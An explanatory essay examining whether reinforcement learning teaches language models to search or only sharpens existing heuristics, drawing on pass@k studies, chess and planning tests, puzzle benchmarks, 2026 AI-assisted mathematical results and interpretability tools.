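*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models generally overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

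The team also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by about 3 more points and pass@256 fell by more than 4. The loss also depended on the training algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, and three of them produced models with slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on these problems, while all six did on the easier MATH-500. So training does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve, though long training did here.

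The trained model mostly solved problems that its base model could also solve. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

Yue and colleagues then checked whether the base model would have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the $T$ tokens of a response the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_T$, each based on the problem and the text so far, then

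$$\text{PPL} = \big(q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T\big)^{-1/T}$$

The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's own more typical responses. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model.

That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The test used only two problems, and perplexity averages over every token. Suppose the base model gives 960 tokens of a trace a probability of 90% each and the other 40 a probability of 10% each. The perplexity is about 1.21, not far above the 1.11 it would be if every token had a probability of 90%. But those 40 tokens might determine which method the model uses and when it checks that method.

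The base model's traces are better evidence that it already had some search behavior. In one published example, it was asked how many residents of an imaginary town own all four of the items listed in the problem. It got a negative number, wrote that there must be an error, and tried again. The second attempt led to an impossible equation, so it tried a third time and reached the correct answer, 73.

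Yue and colleagues present this trace as correct reasoning, but it contains two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out. The model adds up the ownership figures and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later writes 805 instead of 905. These mistakes make the trace poor evidence that the model could solve the problem, though it is still good evidence of backtracking.

### Whether pass@k rewards lucky answers

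Other researchers had already objected that a right answer can come from bad reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts has a fair chance of getting some problems right by luck. Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the traces for the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had answered six of these problems correctly, and they found at least one valid solution for five of them. For the trained model, they found at least one for four of six. The cancelling mistakes suggest that reading traces in this way can miss errors.

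Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Another language model judged each reasoning trace several times. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025. The two models differed little on MATH-500, because the base model could already solve most of the problems with correct reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement.

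Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of traces with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group of traces, the average advantage (the score that decides how strongly training reinforces a trace) is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for sound reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{for unsound reasoning}$$

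where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If 20% of traces are sound, and sound and unsound traces give right answers 90% and 10% of the time, the averages are about +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning without ever inspecting it, as long as $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.

The effect is weaker when unsound reasoning often gives the right answer. After 180 steps of Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning also doesn't have to involve search, so a high score on the stricter measure is not evidence of search.

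Lucky guesses cannot explain all of Yue and colleagues' results, because crossings also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The strict measure also relies on a small reasoning model as its judge, which may be more likely to accept traces written in the style it was trained on.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes measuring reliability directly, by counting the problems on which a model's share of correct answers reaches a chosen threshold. In the ten-problem example, the base model scores 100% at a 1% threshold and 0% at a 50% threshold, while the trained model scores 60% at both. Reliability matters more to most users, but the low threshold is a better test of whether training added anything new.

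### Longer training

Another reply was that researchers had trained models too briefly and on too few kinds of task. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with measures to keep it exploring. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that this expanded what the model could solve, but that after thousands of steps progress stalled and sometimes reversed. ProRL's successor, BroRL, samples more answers per problem instead of only adding steps.

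*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with ProRL, tested ProRL's models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. Across 3,404 problems, the second version solved 48 that its starting model never solved and failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On one graph-colouring puzzle, where neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, though the starting model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On a version with 20 points, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting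 model 40%.

Only the second of these results suggests that training gave the model an ability its starting model lacked in practice. The starting model could still have produced the right answers in principle, because a language model assigns some probability to every possible text. If training raises the chance of a right answer from one in a billion to one in ten, it has formally reweighted an existing possibility, but finding that answer by sampling the starting model would have been impractical.

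ProRL also started from a model that had learned to reason by imitating R1's traces, so this comparison measures what more reinforcement learning added to a reasoning model. Imitation seems to widen the range of problems models can solve. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

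Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same model on the same dataset, once with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and once by imitation of worked solutions. On Minerva, the RLVR model scored 41% with one attempt and the imitation model 36%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model scored 67%, the base model 63% and the RLVR model 55%. Imitation can supply a solution that the model would hardly ever write by itself, whereas RLVR can reinforce a solution only after the model has written it.

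### Newer results on the limit

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) examined whether the published crossings could be due to chance or to the test's rules. Pass@k scores for neighbouring values of $k$ are computed from the same sampled answers, so they rise and fall together, and separate error bars for each value cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang required statistical evidence, over the whole curve at once, that the trained model was ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one.

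Only one of nine public models met that standard at the usual limits on answer length. It did so narrowly, and no longer met the standard after a correction for testing nine models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models as evidence.

Length limits distorted the comparison because a trace that reaches the limit before finishing counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, this happened in 31% of one starting model's attempts and 12% of its trained version's. There was no crossing at that limit, but there was a clear one at 32,000 tokens. A tight limit can therefore hide a crossing as well as create one.

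Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them from ProRL, fell behind their starting model at somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss with up to 128 attempts.

Yang's most informative results concern individual problems. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Training helped with hard problems on average. The losses at large $k$ came from the 2–3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

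To help the trained model solve these problems, Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution, up to 4,096 tokens long. In most cases it still reached a wrong answer. This looks much more like a learned heuristic than search, since a model that compared approaches by where they led should sometimes have continued the correct solution it was given.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the limit comes from how models explore during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that ordinary RLVR makes some previously unsolved problems solvable, but that more problems become unsolvable as training continues. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier ones could lower it.

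*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a problem gives no reward signal when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time. A model trained with RLVR can therefore rarely learn from the problems that would extend the range of what it can solve.

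To get around this, they repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find the ones at the edge of the model's ability.
2. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of those problems.
3. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Cai and colleagues had asked the stronger model to explore several paths and reflect on its work, so the models trained on the 20 solutions could have learned to search better, learned techniques they lacked, or both.

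Yue and colleagues' broadest claim, that RLVR keeps a model within the limits of its base model, now looks wrong as a general rule. Their narrower finding has held up better. With the usual methods, RLVR mostly raises the frequency of right answers that a small model could already produce, and the model often loses the ability to produce a few others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of it comes from mathematics. It does not establish what much longer training does to the largest models.

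### Models trained on records of search

Researchers can teach a model to search rather than wait for search to emerge, as Gandhi, Lee and colleagues did in *Stream of Search* (2024). They wrote out complete searches as text, including the dead ends, and trained a small language model on that text. The task was Countdown, which is like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. The model solved more puzzles than one trained only on the best solution paths. After further training on its own successful attempts, it also solved some puzzles that none of the hand-written search programs had solved.

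An ordinary search program saves each position and can restore it exactly, but, as *TreeFlex* (2026) points out, a model that searches in a single sequence of text has to write an earlier position out again to return to it. Rewriting the position uses tokens and gives the model another chance to make a mistake, which may help explain why some reasoning models backtrack to the wrong point.

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, asked whether learning to search in this way is worth the computation. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. The backtracking models learned from records of depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to the last choice. The direct models trained only on correct solutions and did not learn to backtrack. The researchers compared the two at test time using equal amounts of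 computation. The backtracking model wrote one long trace, while the direct model made many separate attempts and succeeded if any was right.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Better model at equal computation | Direct | Backtracking |
| Puzzles solved by the program that wrote the records | 57% | About 98% |
| Effect of making the backtracking model larger | No improvement | Improvement |

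Countdown with four numbers has a shallow search tree with 1,152 possible paths. The backtracking model copied the program's search order, including its inefficiencies, and could hardly do better than the program. The direct model had learned which combinations were promising and usually found a solution in fewer than ten attempts. A good heuristic with simple external search therefore beat the more elaborate in-context search.

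Part of the problem was that the written searches spelled out too much. When Qin and colleagues removed one intermediate step from them, the backtracking model performed about as well as the direct one. It could apparently work out the missing step within the network. Trace length is therefore a poor measure of how much a model searches.

Backtracking was more useful on the Sudoku boards, which had only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in and so required a long series of correct choices. For example, if a model without backtracking got each of 20 uncertain choices right 80% of the time, it would complete the board in about 1% of attempts. A model that detects a contradiction can go back and keep the choices it made before the mistake.

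Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further on the same puzzles, using the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. In this case, reinforcement learning improved the backtracking model's search. The model did better at every level of computation and solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, well above the original program's 57%. Its pattern of successes also became less like the program's.

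The direct model, by contrast, now solved just over 40% of the puzzles at the first attempt, and these were puzzles it could previously solve within 64 attempts. Extra attempts helped it much less than before because its answers had become so similar, which resembles the crossings in larger models. The same reinforcement learning that strengthened search in the model that already searched reduced the direct model's need for repeated guessing.

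Developers can also use search during training without teaching the model to write out the search. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar, 2026) studies tasks such as planning a delivery route, where many answers are valid and some are better than others. In one of its methods, a program searches over steps that the model suggests, discards invalid ones, and scores the finished plans. The model then trains on the best plan found for each problem. Astorga and colleagues describe the result as reusable heuristics. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its tree search in much the same way.

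### Habits that the base model already has

Qin and colleagues' result suggests that reinforcement learning needs some search to build on. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with existing language models. They gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, and Alibaba's Qwen improved much more than Meta's Llama. Before this training, Qwen already tended to check its results, abandon failing approaches, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target, which Llama rarely did.

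The researchers then trained Llama briefly on examples of these habits, after which reinforcement learning worked about as well for it as for Qwen. This happened even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so the improvement apparently came from the habits rather than from correct solutions.

This supports the idea that RLVR makes existing behaviors more frequent, but those behaviors include parts of search. Checking a result and changing course when it is wrong is close to the definition of online search. Training can therefore make a model better at search even if it adds no new behaviors. The base model's training data may also determine which kinds of search reinforcement learning can strengthen.

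Training also has to teach the model when to use a habit. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this by letting a trained model override some of its base model's tokens. At each step, a program compared the two models' most likely tokens. When these differed, it used the trained model's token; otherwise, the base model continued as usual. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions.

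| Who chose the tokens | Accuracy on 120 AIME problems, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Trained model at disagreements, base model elsewhere | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Changing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the improvement. Just starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third. That opening probably leads the base model to work in a careful style it could already produce, so this part of the gain has little to do with new reasoning ability.

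The later choices mattered more. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not produce the same benefit. The benefit seems to come from choosing where to stop and check.

Replacing a small share of tokens can still have a large effect, because the base model continues from a different text after each replacement. In this experiment, its answers became nearly twice as long. The base model can write most of the words in a search while a few trained decisions determine where the search goes. The experiment does not show whether the trained model makes those decisions by comparing alternatives or by recognising situations in which checking has helped before.

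*Beyond Semantics* (2025), by Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues, questions whether the content of a trace matters at all. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using records from a standard search program. The records followed strict rules, so the researchers could check every step the models wrote. The models often gave a correct path after writing invalid steps.

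The team next paired each maze with the search trace from a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Any help the traces gave therefore cannot have come from following the search they described. In the terms used here, the written evaluations did not determine the choice.

These models learned by imitation on a single type of puzzle, so the result may not carry over to large models trained with RLVR. In some other settings, the content of a trace does matter. For example, deleting the analysis of the chosen move in the four-in-a-row study often changed the decision. Still, the maze experiments show that a model can become more accurate by training on text that looks like search, and write such text itself, yet find its answers in another way.

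## Performance on unfamiliar and unsolved problems

Another way to distinguish search from learned heuristics is to give a model problems unlike those it trained on. A learned heuristic should perform worse as problems become less like the training data, while a search should keep working as long as it has enough compute and some way to evaluate the candidates it generates.

Performance on unfamiliar problems is an imperfect test of whether a model searches, because most searches rely on learned guesses about what to try and how good a position looks. When those guesses get worse, the search does too. Researchers outside AI companies also don't know exactly what the training data contained, so they have to estimate how familiar a problem is.

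### Chess positions at three distances from normal play

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, varied familiarity within a single game. (An earlier version of the paper was called *Trapped in the past?*) They asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions, 500 of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions had come up at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
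- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side, and none of them appeared in the database.
- Random positions had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the board.

The strong chess program Stockfish then estimated how much each move gave away, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as the maximum loss, 1,000.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at two effort settings, which shows what longer reasoning adds to the same model:

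| GPT-5 | Familiar | Near | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minimal effort | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Average loss, moderate effort | 9 | 70 | 287 |
| Illegal moves, minimal effort | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| Illegal moves, moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Tokens per position, moderate effort | 3,400 | 11,800 | 17,000 |

(GPT-5 gave each move in two notations. The losses and illegal moves here are for one of them, and the other gave similar results.)

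These results partly support both sides of the debate. GPT-5 played much worse in unfamiliar positions, as people who doubt that models search would expect. But longer reasoning cut the loss by about two-thirds even on random boards, where those people would expect it to add little.

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise how inefficient the extra reasoning was. Per 1,000 tokens, it reduced loss by 22.5% in familiar positions, 7.2% in near ones and 3.8% in random ones. They take this as a sign that chains of thought mainly amplify memorisation.

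That conclusion depends on how one measures the gain. In hundredths of a pawn, the table gives a gain per 1,000 tokens of about 13 in familiar positions, 31 in near ones and 33 in random ones, which reverses the order. Neither measure is clearly right, since GPT-5 had little left to gain in familiar positions. Diminishing returns are also normal for search. If each position offers three plausible moves, looking one move further ahead triples the work.

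The random positions may be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a program that combines a neural network with tree search, had an average loss of 4 in its best category and 54 in its worst, a ratio of about 14. GPT-5's ratio at moderate effort was roughly twice that. So a system that certainly searches can also decline steeply, though less steeply than GPT-5.

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves better evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. However, the player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22% of the random positions where it was in check, but in only 0.9% of the others. So most of the remaining illegal moves came from missing a check or failing to deal with it. A model that compares several moves but overlooks a check will still choose badly, so these errors are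 stronger evidence that GPT-5 evaluates moves poorly than that it doesn't search.

The researchers also tested two models newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025: Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran both only at their lowest reasoning settings. Both made illegal moves in more than half of the random positions, but this is only weak evidence of how they would perform with more reasoning.

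### Planning problems with the names changed

In a planning problem, the solver must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested an early version of o1 in the week after its release. Most of their problems came from Blocksworld, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time.

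They also disguised the problems by renaming the actions and objects while keeping the rules. This should not affect a program that searches using only the rules. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

The early version of o1 solved 97.8% of the problems with ordinary names, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names, so it clearly relied on the familiar wording. But none of the earlier language models had reached 5% on the disguised problems, so the new training had added some ability that didn't depend on that wording.

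In a further test, o1 solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with ordinary names, each of which needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote out full plans for 54. An exhaustive search would show that no plan works, so o1 evidently did not search exhaustively, or did not do so reliably.

Newer models have surpassed most of these results. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without help from a planning program, solved an average of 97% of problems across four sets from the same benchmark, including disguised Blocksworld. The improvement is uneven, since GPT-5.4 did much worse without a planner than with one.

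In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models a harder test of 360 newly generated problems in eight domains. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the original set of 600 problems. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
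|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when the names changed, while R1 solved 41% fewer. Gemini sometimes identified a disguised domain from its structure, such as Sokoban from a puzzle about pushing things around a grid. But it never identified four of the eight domains, and it solved only seven fewer problems across those four. It also wrote much longer traces for disguised problems, as GPT-5 did for random chess positions.

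A valid plan doesn't always require search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, a method that always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives. Sokoban is a better test of search because a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. However, Gemini also trailed in Miconic, a domain about lifts where the planner solved every problem, so the need for search can't explain all of Gemini's weaknesses.

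### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports a better-known set of failures. The researchers tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of $n$ disks, one at a time, from one of three pegs to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

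"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Beyond some level of difficulty, every model solved almost none of them. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

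In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. He says Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. Some of the problems had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for failing to solve these cases. They removed them from a revised version of their paper.

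Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short. This argument explains less of the failure, because by his own estimate 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first mistake typically came at about move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro give only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

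His most useful experiment asked models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle. In a small number of trials, they nearly always wrote a correct one. They could write the method as a program but could not reliably carry it out move by move. A player who knows the method has no choices to make, so a long Tower of Hanoi solution tests accuracy more than search. Someone who gets each move right 99% of the time would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle in only about 8% of attempts.

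River Crossing is a better test of search, because the solver has to find an order of crossings that keeps everyone safe. The models Apple tested mostly failed even the three-pair version, which takes 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of the puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had not seen enough of them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. It reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. One possible explanation is that the model applies a repeating method where one exists and has to search, less successfully, where one doesn't.

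Apple's paper also contains evidence for search, which got less attention. The researchers compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions and gave both the same number of tokens, so that the non-reasoning versions could make many separate attempts. The reasoning models still solved more puzzles of medium difficulty. Claude's traces for these puzzles tended to contain wrong solutions first and correct ones later. A long trace therefore seems to do more than repeated guessing, at least on these puzzles.

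### The mathematics of 2026

If people have already solved a puzzle, a model may have seen the solution or something close to it. Open mathematical problems avoid this difficulty because no training set contains the answers. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems.

The first was to determine how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. As OpenAI explained in May, mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. One of the company's internal models found an infinite family of better arrangements.

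In July, Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that move points around using polynomial formulas. According to the conjecture, any such map that can be undone near every point can also be undone as a whole. The counterexample, in three dimensions, sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone as a whole.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that in December an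 internal Anthropic model settled this decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces by constructing a counterexample.

Millidge argued that an amortized system stays close to its data. These discoveries refute that claim if it means that a trained system cannot produce important results that aren't in its data. They don't refute a weaker version, in which the system needs known methods but can combine them in new ways.

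The unit distance result fits that weaker version fairly well. Alon, Bloom and other mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof trace its crucial ideas to earlier work in other areas. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model did not invent anything fundamentally new. But the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman pointed out in the same article that AI systems can try all the known methods and keep going for longer than people can, which sounds more like search.

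Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to define what counts as a model's training data. A model trained on its own successful proofs has learned from mathematics that no person wrote, so its intuition could extend well beyond the human literature even if it did no searching when given a new problem.

### How much of the work the traces did

Some of these systems certainly searched. The best-documented case is a smaller result related to the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. In August, Anthropic described how a research version of Claude had raised that figure to 67.2%.

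A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked Claude to try the hypothesis itself. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. He asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

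The system as a whole performed online search. Claude generated many ideas, worked out whether they led anywhere and dropped the ones that didn't. The work was spread over many agents and programs, so it is much harder to say how much of this search happened within a single trace. The successful idea again combined existing results, some recent and one from 2000.

Most of the other results come with less information about the effort involved. Smithsonian Magazine notes that OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the unit distance model's reasoning. The effort matters because a large number of attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a model finds a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, 30,000 attempts and a reliable checker give it a 95% chance of success. The system would have solved the problem by external search, even if a typical trace made no progress.

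Proof checkers make this kind of search much easier. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote its Navier–Stokes result entirely in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis proof was also written in Lean, and Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that a formal version of the invariant subspace counterexample passed proof checkers. If developers use a checker only at the end, it just confirms that the proof is right. A model that can run the checker while it works can also find out where each attempt fails, so it doesn't have to do that part of the evaluation in its trace.

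People also contributed, to very different degrees:

- Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), described the unit distance result as one that an AI produced autonomously.
- For the Jacobian counterexample, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits a mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.
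- Alpöge also worked on Navier–Stokes with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. They built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, and Buckmaster posted about their progress hours before OpenAI's announcement.
- For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

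An expert who chooses the approach removes much of the search before the model starts. The unit distance result is therefore the best evidence here that a model can find its own approach to an unfamiliar problem, but the model's original trace is not public.

These results also concern only the amount of search, not its scope or its objective.

### Intuition that narrows a search

Much of this evidence fits a view between pure search and pure recall, in which the model uses learned intuition to pick a few promising options and then searches among them, as AlphaGo did.

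A little intuition saves an enormous amount of work. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each with 30 possible continuations. A blind search would face

$$30^{10} \approx 590 \text{ trillion}$$

possible arguments. If intuition narrows each step to three continuations, only $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ remain. The saving comes with a risk, because if the right continuation is not among the three, no amount of searching among the others will find it.

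The Jacobian counterexample shows how large the difference can be. The mathematician Terence Tao analysed it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The map consists of three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables. Each polynomial can have up to 120 coefficients, so there are 360 to choose. The map can be a counterexample only if more than 1,300 quantities calculated from those coefficients are all zero. Even if each coefficient were limited to −1, 0 or 1, there would be about $10^{172}$ maps to try. Tao concluded that brute force was highly unlikely to find a counterexample, although checking this one takes only a short calculation.

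He then gave an explanation that makes the example look much less miraculous. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can arise from three such products, because any of the roots could have come from the linear factor. But if the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so someone who knows the original factors can still tell which root comes from the linear factor. With a suitable rule to fix the scale of the factors, multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample requires.

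The multiplication map has too many dimensions, so the last step is to find a three-dimensional slice of it that is equivalent to ordinary space. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of slice, and one of them works. This approach reduces the search from $10^{172}$ maps to three kinds of slice.

Mathematicians worked out this explanation afterward, and Claude Fable may have found the map another way. But any feasible method must narrow the possibilities drastically before checking them.

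The middle position also explains why models decline gradually as problems become less familiar. Their intuition gets worse, so they have to consider more options and miss the right one more often. GPT-5 used five times as many tokens on random chess positions as on familiar ones and still played worse. Pure recall would not explain why those extra tokens helped so much. When the names in a puzzle changed, o1 lost more than half its solutions, which pure search over the rules would not explain.

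It remains unclear how much of this performance comes from intuition and how much from search. Gemini 3.1 Pro might handle disguised problems better than R1 because it searches better, or because it has learned more general heuristics. With AlphaGo Zero, researchers could measure each part by turning off the tree search and letting the network play alone. A similar test for the 2026 discoveries would be to run the same model on the same problem many times without a proof checker, vary the limit on the length of its trace, and record how often it finds the answer at each limit.

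## Evidence from inside the network

Accuracy and written traces are both indirect evidence of how a model reaches its answers. In the maze experiments, small models wrote text that looked like search but found their paths in some other way. A network could also compare options without writing any of them down. To detect either case, researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They have three main tools:

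- A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as a future chess move, from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often tell what a feature responds to.
- In a causal intervention, researchers change some activations and see whether the output changes. They may set them to zero or copy them from a run on a different input, a method called activation patching.

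Of the three, only interventions can test the last condition for search, that the evaluation determines the choice.

### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's neural network without its usual tree search. The network picks a move in a single forward pass and still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

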